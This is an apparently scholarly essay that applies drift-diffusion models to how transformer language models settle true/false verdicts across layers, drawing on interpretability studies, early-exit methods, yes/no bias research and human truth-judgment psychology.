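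A researcher could likewise test whether the margin at layer 16 helps to predict the final output once the margin at layer 24 is known. If it does, later layers must use information about the verdict that the margin at layer 24 does not capture. Missing recordings could not explain the result, because software can save every number in the residual stream. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that layer 16 would help. Its classifier used only the changes in activations between layers, and it distinguished valid from spurious reasoning better than conventional probes did. If a single running total held all the relevant information, the path to that total would not matter. But the classifier may have done better partly because a sequence of changes contains far more numbers than one layer does.

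Averaging can hide steps, but it cannot create them. If an average margin rises by 2 at one layer, the individual margins rose by 2 on average at that layer. The abrupt changes in multiple-choice questions are therefore real features of the label scores, while the steady rises that Marín reported after correct answers could consist of many steps at different depths. A single measure of timing is no help in such cases. Riccio and Maturo summarise when a word's prediction settles by the centre of its changes across layers:

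D = Σ d_ℓ |Δ_ℓ| / Σ |Δ_ℓ|

Here d_ℓ is a layer's relative depth and Δ_ℓ is the change in the prediction at that layer. A jump at 60% of the model's depth and a steady rise from 40% to 80% both give a D of 0.6.

### A decision at a deadline

A transformer always runs all its layers, so it is like a person who must answer exactly when a bell rings. The mathematics is simpler than with bounds. Starting from zero, the total after T layers has a normal distribution with mean vT and variance s²T. If the answer is "true" whenever the total is positive, the share of true claims that the accumulator gets right is

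P = Φ(vT / (s√T)) = Φ(v√T / s)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With v = 0.2, s = 1 and 32 layers, the formula gives Φ(1.13), or about 87%.

As in the jar example, using a fixed amount of evidence is inefficient. The accumulator needs about 48 layers to reach 92% accuracy without bounds, compared with an average of 25 with them. But unlike the basic model with bounds, the deadline version allows the final margin to vary from claim to claim, as it does in transformers.

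The formula changes if claims differ in their drift. Suppose the drift rates of true claims have a mean of v̄ and a standard deviation of η. Then

P = Φ( v̄ / √(η² + s²/T) )

More layers reduce the effect of the noise but not of η, so accuracy cannot exceed Φ(v̄/η). In a purely ballistic process that starts from zero, s is 0 and depth does not affect accuracy, because a straight path from zero never changes sign. In the table, η is 0.177 in the ballistic case so that the two processes match at layer 32.

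| Layers | Diffusion (v = 0.2, s = 1) | Ballistic (v̄ = 0.2, η = 0.177) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 87% |
| 8 | 71% | 87% |
| 16 | 79% | 87% |
| 32 | 87% | 87% |
| 64 | 95% | 87% |

Random starting points would make ballistic accuracy rise with depth too, so a real comparison would have to estimate them.

Qwen's results on CommonsenseQA match neither column. Accuracy stays near chance for 24 layers, reaches 87% at layer 25 and then stops improving. If accumulation began only at layer 25, a diffusion process that got 87% of two-way choices right after one layer would get 99% right after four. This comparison is rough, because these questions have four options and questions that the model cannot answer would limit the accuracy of any process. Still, the flat stretch after layer 25 leaves little for continued accumulation to explain.

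### What a threshold can still mean

Although no bound stops the computation, a margin might still reach a level from which it rarely turns back. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines such a point for yes-or-no answers over the tokens that a model writes before it answers. Applied to layers, the definition becomes

commitment layer = min{ℓ : |margin_ℓ| ≥ γ, and the margin keeps its sign from ℓ to the last layer}

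With γ = 0, this is the decision layer. A larger γ excludes layers where the margin has the right sign but is close to zero.

The paper also warns against a circular argument. If a model always writes its most likely next word, restarting it partway through its reasoning reproduces the same answer. That doesn't show the model had already committed to the answer. Similarly, the vectors after layer 3 fully determine the final output because every later step is deterministic, but the model may not have computed anything about the claim by then. To show commitment, a researcher has to change something and check whether the answer stays the same.

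The definition also can't be applied until the last layer has run, because the margin could still change sign before then. A threshold in the drift-diffusion model takes effect as soon as the path reaches it. We can test whether a transformer has a similar threshold by counting reversals, in which the margin reaches some level but ends with the opposite sign. Take a true claim with v = 0.2 and s = 1 whose margin reaches +2 with 16 layers left. Without a bound, its final margin has a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 4, so about 10% of such paths should end on the wrong side. If the margin instead reaches −2 at that layer, 62% should recover. A bound at ±2 would prevent both kinds of reversal. If researchers found far fewer reversals beyond some level of the margin than the unbounded model predicts, that level would be acting like a threshold.

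### Early exit as a stopping rule

Engineers have given some transformers a stopping rule to save computation. In this method, called early exit, the model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction is confident enough (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*). *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) measures confidence by entropy, which is low when most of the probability belongs to a few words. The model stops when entropy falls below a set level, and the paper compares this rule to decision thresholds in the brain.

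If all the probability belongs to "True" and "False", a limit on entropy is exactly equivalent to a pair of bounds on the margin. For example, an entropy of 0.47 bits means that one of the two words has a probability of 90%, so the margin is plus or minus 2.2. A stricter limit makes the model slower and more accurate, as wider bounds do in the drift-diffusion model.

Other exit rules resemble an accumulator less. PABEE, a 2020 method reviewed in *Looped Transformers* (2026), stops when the prediction has stayed the same over several consecutive layers. A margin that stays at 0.1 would satisfy this rule as well as one that stays at 5. Looped transformers run the same block of layers repeatedly. Some learn a probability of stopping after each repetition and stop once these probabilities add up to a set total, so their threshold applies to the accumulated probability of stopping, not to evidence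 for an answer. Still, a steady drift is more plausible in looped transformers than in an ordinary stack of layers, because each repetition uses the same weights.

An ordinary transformer has no incentive to decide early. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* treats stopping as a balance between reward and cost:

Y_ℓ = g(h_ℓ) − c·ℓ

Here g(h_ℓ) is the value of answering from the state at layer ℓ, and c is the penalty for running one more layer. Wald's test strikes a similar balance because each observation carries a penalty, but standard training doesn't penalize running another layer.

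Measurements by Wei and colleagues suggest that recent models use nearly all of their layers. They let each model stop when the prediction at a layer was similar enough to the final one, which a practical system couldn't do because it wouldn't yet have the final prediction. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama2-7B could skip an average of 4.7% of its layers while losing no more than about five percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.18% for Llama3-8B and 0.10% for Qwen3-8B. The highest figure was 7.3%, for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model.

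These figures can be consistent with an answer that settles at layer 18 of 32, because the two kinds of study use different criteria. The ranking of four letters at one position can be final while the probabilities of thousands of other words are still changing. Wei and colleagues required the scores of the whole vocabulary to match for every token of the model's reply, and errors in early tokens carry over into later ones. A true-or-false verdict could therefore settle well before a safe exit is possible.

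### How to fit the models to verdict margins

A direct test would start with several hundred true and false claims, including negated versions, each in perhaps ten wordings. A researcher would measure the margin at every layer and correct each layer's zero point using a separate set of claims. Paraphrases would replace repeated trials, so differences between wordings of one claim would estimate s, and differences between claims would estimate η. The substitution is imperfect because rewording a claim may change the strength of the evidence, whereas repeating a trial in psychology does not.

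Dividing each layer's margins by their spread would make layers easier to compare, but it would also make the variance the same at every layer, whatever the process. The prediction about variance could then no longer be tested. Correlations between layers are a safer test because the division doesn't change them. The next table gives the predicted correlations for several candidate processes, without readout error.

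| Process | Average path | Layers 8 and 32 | Layers 24 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without bounds | Straight line | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Ballistic, same start for all claims | Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-reverting, k = 0.1 | Rises, then levels off | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Single-step switch at layer 20 | Flat, then a jump | None | 1 |
| Logistic curve | S-shaped | 1 | 1 |

The mean-reverting process follows the equation

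dX = k(μ − X) dt + s dW

It pulls the margin towards a level μ, so old evidence fades, as it does in an accumulator with a leak. The switch keeps the margin at zero until one layer and then moves it to a height that differs between claims. The logistic curve is

margin_ℓ = M / (1 + exp(−(ℓ − c)/w))

M is the final height, c the midpoint and w the width of the rise. The curve is almost a step when w is small and almost a ramp when w is large. The table covers the case where only M differs between claims. If the timing also varies, the correlations fall and the average path becomes smoother than the individual ones.

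Before fitting the models to real margins, the researcher should fit them to margins simulated from each process, with the same number of claims and layers. This shows whether the fitting recovers the parameters used in the simulation and whether the comparison picks the right process. Either check could fail, because a diffusion process that starts at layer 24 with a very high drift rate looks much like a switch, so the starting layer and the drift rate can compensate for each other. Fits with falling bounds have a similar weakness in human data, where non-decision time can compensate for the shape of the bound.

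The models should be compared on claims held out from fitting. All the wordings of a claim must stay on the same side of the split, or a model could score well because it was fitted to the same claim in other words. Each model should predict whole paths, because the 32 layers are correlated and can't be treated as separate observations. To test for a threshold, the researcher could add a version of the diffusion model in which the margin stops moving once it reaches a bound. Comparing the winning model with a purely statistical one, which has a free average at each layer and a free correlation between every pair of layers, would show whether the winner describes the paths well or is only better than poor rivals.

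### Evidence that arrives along the text

Wald's test adds up observations that arrive one after another. A transformer's layers receive nothing new from outside, since the whole prompt is there from the start. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, show what this means in a setting where the right answer has a known formula. They trained two-layer transformers to look at labelled examples from two groups and decide which group a new point x belongs to. In one task the groups had different averages, k + μ and k − μ. The log-likelihood ratio, which is the quantity that Wald's test accumulates, is then

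log[p(x | group 1) / p(x | group 0)] = 2μᵀ(x − k)

In the other task, the groups had the same average but different spreads, so the ratio depended on how far the point was from the centre.

The networks learned both tasks fairly well. On the spread task they were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a calculation that knew the true parameters, and their scores ranked the points almost exactly as the true ratio did. On the averages task they reached 78.3%, compared with 84.6%. Accuracy hardly changed when Chaudhry and Gadkari removed all information about the order of the examples, so the networks treated the evidence as a set, not a sequence.

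The logit lens showed the decision at different depths on the two tasks. When the averages differed, an early readout already followed the true ratio, but when the spreads differed, the correlation stayed near zero until the last layer. The best possible accuracy was almost the same on both tasks, so weaker evidence does not explain the later decision. Comparing spreads requires squaring distances from the centre, which seems to need an extra layer. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic claims separate late, which could have a similar cause. Chaudhry and Gadkari leave sequential tests like Wald's to future work.

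Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, did make the evidence arrive in sequence. They showed seven language models one letter per turn and finally asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A running difference between the two counts solves the task. To find out how much each letter mattered, they fitted

y = b + Σ w_i x_i

Here x_i is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else, and y is how strongly the model's final output favours the first target. A perfect counter would give every position the same weight w_i. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had most of the weight, and performance was close to guessing. Writing out their reasoning first made the weights nearly uniform.

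The heavy weight on late letters resembles the weighting of a leaky accumulator, but Xue and colleagues caution that the weights describe how the input affects the answer and do not measure an internal total. In the examples they inspected, the models that reasoned went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts. The length of this reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the two counts were. In a bounded diffusion process, closeness would matter most.

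Written reasoning is also the subject of Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, who call their model a drift-diffusion system. Their unit of time is a sentence. They recorded the last-layer vector at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 pieces of reasoning from eight language models, and described its movement by

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

Z is a hidden state that switches between four regimes, each with its own drift and noise. A single linear rule explained about 51% of the variance in the next vector, and the four-regime version explained about 68%. Noise makes more literal sense here than across layers, because a model that samples its words at random can take a different path each time. But the equation has no bound, and Carson and Reisizadeh fitted it to reproduce the course of the reasoning, not to predict which answer the model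 would reach.

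## Does a model need less evidence to call a claim true than to call it false?

Suppose a model calls 88% of true claims true, but also calls 59% of false claims true. It favours "true", but it may not need less evidence for that answer. Its verdict might start closer to "true", something might push it towards "true" at every layer, or true claims might provide stronger evidence. The drift-diffusion model has a parameter for each, and decision times can distinguish some of these possibilities.

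### Same answers, different decision times

The accumulator from the earlier examples has a noise of 1 per layer and a drift of 0.2 for true claims and −0.2 for false ones. If it starts at 0 with bounds at +2 for "true" and −2 for "false", it accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Now move the bounds to +1 and −3, so that "true" needs one unit of evidence and "false" needs three. The formula for P, with z = 3 and a = 4, gives

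true claims: P = (1 − e^(−1.2)) / (1 − e^(−1.6)) = 0.88

false claims: P = (1 − e^(1.2)) / (1 − e^(1.6)) = 0.59

Leaving the bounds at +2 and −2 but starting the accumulator at +1 gives the same result, because the path again has one unit to climb or three to fall. The equation dX = v dt + s dW contains only changes in X, so adding a constant to the starting point and both bounds has no effect. In the basic model, unequal thresholds and a shifted starting point therefore predict the same choices and decision times, and no experiment on behaviour can separate them. In a leaky accumulator their predictions can differ, because the leak depends on the value of X.

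Whether such a shift is a fault depends on the share of claims that are true. A start at +1 is right if 60% are true, because each unit of X corresponds to 0.4 in log-odds here and log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.4. The accumulator's "true" and "false" answers are then each correct 69% of the time. If half of the claims are true, its "true" answers are correct 60% of the time and its "false" answers 77%.

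A constant push adds the same amount to the drift of every claim. With bounds at +2 and −2, a push of 0.288 changes the drifts to 0.488 and 0.088, which again gives 88% and 59%. The choices are the same as with a shifted start, but the decision times are different:

| What favours "true" | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Mean layers to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 31% | 3.8 for either answer |
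| Nearer threshold or shifted start | 88% | 59% | 2.2 for "true", 4.8 for "false" |
| Constant push of 0.288 | 88% | 59% | 3.1 on true claims, 4.0 on false claims |
| Stronger evidence from true claims (drift 0.4) | 83% | 31% | 3.3 on true claims, 3.8 on false claims |

A shifted start makes the accumulator's decision time depend on which answer it gives. With a push, the time varies from claim to claim, but for any given claim it is the same for both answers.

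The last two rows are harder to tell apart. Drifts of 0.4 and −0.2 could mean that true claims provide twice as much evidence as false ones, or that each provides 0.3 and a push towards "true" adds 0.1. Claims that carry no evidence either way would distinguish these explanations, because only a push would move them towards "true".

### What the final answer can and cannot show

Most studies of language models record answers but no decision times. Researchers can then turn to signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the tendency to give one answer. If H is the share of true claims that a model calls true, and F is the share of false claims that it calls true, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) are

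d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the verdicts separate true claims from false ones, and a negative criterion c means a bias towards "true". The unbiased accumulator has a d′ of 0.99 and a c of 0. With a shifted start or a constant push, d′ is 0.93 and c is −0.69.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an extreme criterion in a pilot study where language models judged whether people or AI had written German chat messages. Under every prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written. Yet its confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, so it could tell them apart much better than its answers showed. Laubrock also points out that a misplaced criterion cannot push sensitivity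 below chance, so it cannot explain why a model would rank false claims above true ones.

However, a negative c does not prove that a model has a low threshold for "true". The value of c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two kinds of claim, and stronger evidence from one kind moves that midpoint. In the example above, the bounds are symmetric, but c is −0.23 because the evidence from true claims is stronger.

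A shifted start is also hard to distinguish from a steady push in a transformer because the model always runs to the last layer. After 32 layers, a starting shift of 1 and a push of 1/32 per layer have each added 1 to the margin, so they can't be told apart from the final output. They could be told apart at intermediate layers, since the shift is there from the beginning, while the push has added only 0.25 by layer 8 and 0.5 by layer 16. But an offset in the readout can look just like a shifted start.

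### Why repeated statements seem truer

People are more likely to call a statement true if they have seen it before. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) studied this illusory truth effect in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* by fitting a diffusion model to the judgments of 75 people. Some statements were new, and participants had seen the others ten minutes or a week earlier. Repetition biased responses towards "true", increased the drift rate and shortened the non-decision time. These effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

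In a second experiment, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions they had already seen, so the researchers could time reading and answering separately. When they modelled only the time spent on the answer, repetition no longer affected the drift, but the bias towards "true" remained. The drift effect returned when they added the reading time. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may start accumulating evidence while they read the question. Faster reading could also have shown up in the model as faster accumulation.

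A shifted start should matter more when people are in a hurry, because they set their bounds closer together. Suppose half of the claims are true and the accumulator starts at +0.5. It reaches the "true" bound first 61% of the time with bounds at +2 and −2, and 75% of the time with bounds at +1 and −1. A push toward "true" in the drift has less effect under time pressure. A push of 0.1 leads to a "true" verdict 58% of the time with the wide bounds and 55% with the narrow ones. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected time pressure to strengthen the illusory truth effect, but found no increase in three experiments. This counts against a shifted start as the whole explanation, although the changes under time pressure could roughly cancel out if a shift and a push both contribute.

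Repetition might also make people use what they know less often. Schmidt and Heck (2024) compare two models that Lisa Fazio and colleagues proposed in 2015. In one, people rely on familiarity only if they don't know the answer. In the other, familiarity comes first, and people use their knowledge only when they aren't relying on it. Let k be the probability of knowing the answer and f the probability of relying on familiarity. The share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted is then

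knowledge first: k

familiarity first: (1 − f)k

If k is 0.5 and f rises from 0 to 0.2, the gap stays at 50 percentage points in the first model and falls to 40 in the second, so people get worse at telling true from false only in the second model.

A person's starting point and drift can also favour opposite answers. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues, 2024) fitted the diffusion model to people's decisions about sharing news headlines. People started slightly closer to sharing, especially with misleading headlines, but their drift favoured not sharing. The fits included responses of up to 100 seconds, although the model suits much quicker decisions. Wanting to share a headline also differs from believing it.

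### Do people believe first and doubt later?

In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. This claim, which they traced to the philosopher Spinoza, is stronger than saying that people are biased towards "true". Participants read definitions of unfamiliar words, such as "A monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. When a second task interrupted them at that moment, they were more likely to remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false.

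Critics questioned how general this result was, because learning that a monishna is not a star gives people almost nothing to remember. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov reported in 2005 that the asymmetry disappeared for statements that are informative when false. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant background knowledge could reject false statements even while distracted.

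Timothy Levine's truth-default theory mainly concerns whether people believe that a speaker is honest. Its central claim, according to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), is that honesty and passive belief are the default in human communication. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) says that people become suspicious only after a strong trigger, such as an inconsistency or a warning from someone else, and that they recognise truthful statements better than deceptive ones. A bias towards "true" is enough to produce this difference. The accumulator with the nearer "true" bound judges 88% of true claims correctly but only 41% of false ones, even though true and false claims provide equally strong evidence.

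In accumulator terms, Levine's theory implies that accumulation often doesn't begin, while Gilbert's implies that every path starts past the "true" bound and has to be brought back if the claim is false. A transformer that worked as Gilbert proposed would have positive margins for all claims in its early layers, including "Paris is not in Australia". The early layers that Poulis and colleagues probed instead ranked true negated claims like this one below false ones because they had not yet applied the "not", which looks more like word association than automatic acceptance.

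### Separate signals for true, false and neither

The most extensive comparison of truth and falsehood inside language models comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose sixteen models include both base and chat versions. They define a model's verdict on a claim φ by the support it has in the model's internal knowledge:

true if P(φ) ≥ ζ

false if P(not φ) ≥ ξ

neither if both probabilities fall short

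The thresholds ζ and ξ can differ, so the definition allows a model to need less support for "true" than for "false". The experiments test whether separate probes can pick out true claims, false claims, and claims about invented things (such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"). They do not estimate the two thresholds.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared depths by finding the layer by which each probe had reached half of its total score over all layers. The probes for true and false claims usually reached this point between 50% and 75% of the way through the model. They often reached it at the same depth in chat models but at different depths in base models. Probes for invented claims tended to work well in earlier layers, perhaps because unfamiliar combinations of tokens stand out early.

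This asymmetry concerns where probes can read the information, not how much of it a model needs before answering. The probes' tasks also differ, with one separating true claims from false and invented ones and another separating false claims from true and invented ones. If invented claims resemble false ones more than true ones, the second task will be harder even if true and false claims provide equally strong evidence.

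Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tried moving the residual stream along each probe's direction. This changed the probability of the correct completion in a consistent way for 80.1% of statements with the "true" direction and 76.2% with the "false" direction. These averages exclude cases where the intervention failed altogether. The difference is small, so it is weak evidence that the model uses the two signals differently.

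When the researchers asked the models directly, the models erred toward different answers. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B called about a third of true word definitions false, and about a third of invented ones false as well. Gemma-2-9B chose "neither" too often for cities and definitions but "true" too often for medical claims. Because its preference changes with the topic, one fixed threshold could not explain it.

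### What happens when "true" covers more claims

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the boundary around "true" by changing what it covered. They relabelled invented or fictional claims as true (a fictional claim might place Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean) and retrained probes on the same sixteen models. They also gave the models 100 such claims as context and then asked about real ones. The table shows the share of all true test statements that lost their "true" verdict.

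| Statements | Probe, invented claims relabelled | Probe, fictional claims relabelled | Prompt with invented claims | Prompt with fictional claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical uses | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

The retrained probes no longer accepted 47% of the word definitions that the original probes had accepted. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so this figure cannot describe a change in the model's own threshold. A lower bar for "true" cannot explain the result either, since lowering the bar on the same score can only add accepted claims, and here 3,233 true definitions lost their "true" verdict while 785 gained one. The score itself must have changed, because retraining fitted the probe to a direction that would group real and invented definitions together.

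The prompting results do concern the model's answers. Adding invented claims to the context removed 59% of the "true" verdicts that the models had originally given to true city statements. Adding fictional claims removed 43%, and there was no comparison with a context of 100 ordinary sentences. Some of the effect may therefore come from the length or oddness of the prompt.

### A word, a verdict or an assertion

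Many studies of "yes-bias" measure a preference for an answer word rather than a lower standard of evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish, and found that rephrasing a question as yes-or-no significantly changed their answers.

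A model's answers are more informative when it has no relevant knowledge, because the evidence should then be close to zero. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether a model had correct, incorrect or insufficient knowledge. The models tended to answer "no" when their knowledge was insufficient, which is the opposite of a truth default. This could come from a starting point nearer "no" or a constant push towards it. But the format of the prompt influenced the answers more than the meaning of the negative response did, so part of the preference may be for the word "no".

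Some of these biases can be removed without giving the model new information. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) corrected the answers of 12 open models for their preference for certain options, which also improved performance. The models must therefore have had evidence that their uncorrected answers did not reflect. The correction based on log-probabilities depended heavily on the model, dataset and prompt format, which is hard to reconcile with a single general threshold for truth.

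In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the word "yes" and the affirmative verdict always go together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by asking ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. The questions varied in whether they asked the model to approve or oppose an action, in the order of the options, and in whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B. Let p₊ be the probability of accepting a claim when "yes" means acceptance, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

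stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

For example, a model might answer "yes" with probability 0.9 to "Is it true that Agadir is in Morocco?" and "no" with probability 0.6 to "Is it false that Agadir is in Morocco?" Both answers imply that the claim is true. The stance is 0.5, and the bias towards "yes" is 0.3.

In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values favour "no". A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. The preference for the affirmative verdict was only 0.04 and could have been zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, which fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting. This preference is the result that most resembles a lower standard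 for accepting a claim, but it concerns moral approval, and a shifted starting point or a constant push towards the affirmative verdict would produce it just as well.

Huang also found that biases show up mainly when a model is close to undecided. Suppose one wording raises the log-odds of acceptance by 0.5 and another lowers them by 0.5. The probability of acceptance then differs between the two wordings by 24 percentage points if the log-odds are otherwise 0, but by only about two points if they are 4. A test of easy facts could therefore miss a large shift in the log-odds.

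The word and the verdict also overlap inside the network. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) took a direction that separates "Yes" from "No" judgments at 75% of the model's depth and added it to the activations. Each unit added raised the log-odds of the verdict "correct" by 2.39 when the answers were "Yes" and "No", by 1.30 when they were A and B, and by 0.46 when the letters swapped meanings. If the effects of the verdict and the answer words add up, the verdict accounts for 0.88, the average of the two letter conditions, and the answer words account for most of the original 2.39. At 90% of depth, the effect with swapped letters became slightly negative.

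### When "true" really needs less support

One small model needed fewer messages in favour of a claim to accept it than messages against it to reject it. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, gave Llama-3.1-8B climate claims along with messages in which other AI agents called each claim true or false. On average, a message for "true" had 1.44 times the weight of a message for "false", so if nothing else affected the verdict, it would be evenly balanced with 41% of the messages in favour. The difference came from the weight of the messages, not from a lower threshold for "true".

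The wording of the claim also affected the model's answer before it had read any messages from other copies of itself. Fukushima put 32 copies of the model in groups that exchanged messages over eight rounds. On four false claims, the average share of agents that ended with the correct answer ranged from 0% to 43%. After Fukushima negated each claim, making it true, the range was 98% to 100%. Most agents accepted the claim in both versions, so they were not favouring true content. Fukushima calls the effect of the wording a threshold, but it is an offset in the log-odds. Without decision times, it could equally be a shifted starting point or a push towards one answer.

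Neither effect holds in every model. A second model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, did not consistently follow the assertion. In Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio of the message weights was 1.03, which is indistinguishable from equal weighting. That model is newer as well as larger, so size may not explain the difference.

Results can also favour "false". *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a masked diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in hidden words and is unrelated to drift-diffusion. The model's verdict followed the justification it was given 85.6% of the time when the justification refuted the claim, but only 26.6% of the time when it supported the claim. The researchers had hidden words that gave the verdict away, but refutations still contained telling words such as "hoax", while supporting texts lost most of their clear signals. The paper suggests that the model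 then fell back on an expectation that claims under fact-checking are usually false. The result therefore reflects both weaker evidence for "true" and a prior towards "false".

Differences in accuracy alone are even weaker evidence about thresholds. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fifteen older models would confirm that a user held a belief the user had just stated. They were right 92.1% of the time when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. The correct answer was always "yes", so the facts were interfering with the models' answers to a question about the user.

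### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would independently vary whether the sentence is true, whether it is negated, which answer word means "true", and the prior odds that a sentence is true. For the city of Agadir, the four sentences would be "Agadir is in Morocco", "Agadir is not in Morocco", "Agadir is in Peru" and "Agadir is not in Peru". "Yes" would mean that the sentence is true in half of the prompts, and "No" would mean that in the other half. Each prompt would also give the share of true sentences in the set as 20%, 50% or 80%, making 24 conditions per city.

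At each layer, the researcher would take the log-odds of the answer that means "true" over the answer that means "false", and fit

margin = β + e·τ + u·p + q·τp + g·m + r·log[π/(1 − π)]

As before, τ is +1 for true sentences and p is +1 for affirmative ones, with −1 for their opposites. The variable m is +1 if "Yes" means "true" and −1 if "No" does, and π is the stated share of true sentences. The coefficients then separate the explanations:

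- β is the preference for the verdict "true", whatever word expresses it.
- e is the effect of truth itself.
- u is a preference for accepting affirmative sentences over negated ones.
- q is the association between the city and the country, which ignores the "not".
- g is the pull of the word "Yes".
- r is 1 if the model uses the stated share as a statistician would.

If r is 1, raising the stated share of true sentences from 50% to 80% should raise the margin by log 4, or 1.39. Laubrock made this comparison for judgments of who wrote a text. The log-odds of base models shifted by less than the stated change, and those of most versions with further training shifted by more. Measuring r also makes β easier to interpret. If β is 0.4 and r is 1, the model treats the sentences as though 60% were true when the stated share is 50%.

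How β changes across layers would then show whether the preference is a shifted starting point or a push. If β appears only in the last few layers, that would suggest the preference arises when the model prepares its answer. A second readout would have to confirm the pattern.

Claims about invented cities could then distinguish a push toward "true" from stronger evidence for true claims than against false ones. If true claims average a margin of 3 and false claims −1, a push predicts a margin of about 1 for a neutral claim, while unequal evidence predicts 0. But claims about invented cities may not be neutral, because a lack of knowledge seems to make models answer "no". A safer test would put the evidence in the prompt, varying the number of sources that say an invented city is in a country or deny it. The researcher could then count how many sources it takes to change the verdict in each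 direction.

None of these steps measures a threshold at which the verdict settles, but the reversal count described earlier can if the researcher applies it separately to positive and negative margins. Suppose half of the claims are true and the margin follows the unbiased accumulator without bounds. With 16 layers left, 37% of the paths at +1 should end below zero, and 37% of those at −1 above it. If paths at +1 almost never reversed while those at −1 reversed at the predicted rate, and a push could not explain the difference, "true" would have the nearer threshold.

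## Does an intermediate verdict or the final output show what the model believes?

Suppose a model answers "False" to the claim that Agadir is in Morocco, but a probe at layer 18 of 32 classifies the claim as true. The model may believe the claim and be denying it. Or its middle layers may only associate the two names, while the full computation places Agadir elsewhere. Either explanation fits both results, so choosing between them requires a standard for what makes an internal state a belief.

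### What would make an internal state a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that payment is no incentive to a language model, and that its behaviour is almost entirely text. They therefore look for beliefs in the activations and set four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

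A readout meets the accuracy condition if it gives the right answer on simple, settled questions that the model should be able to answer. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, most of them should be true. But other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, coincide with truth on any set of claims that people can label with confidence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were accurate across several topics, but their dataset contained no negated claims. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated claims about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

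Coherence means that verdicts on related claims fit together. A model that believes "Agadir is in Morocco" should reject "Agadir is not in Morocco", and rewording a claim should not change the verdict. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, a model should not accept both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even. But coherence is also too weak on its own, because a probe could track what most Westerners believe instead of what the model believes, and those claims are roughly coherent too.

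Uniformity requires the same readout to work across topics. If true claims about cities lie in one direction and true claims about numbers lie in the opposite one, a readout that works for cities would misclassify claims about numbers. The last condition, use, requires the representation to help produce the model's behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less belief-like.

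### Decoding, influence and use

Because later layers may ignore what a probe finds, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Decoding: a readout can predict the right answer from the activations at some layer.
- Influence: changing those activations changes the final output.
- Use: the model relied on that information when it produced its output.

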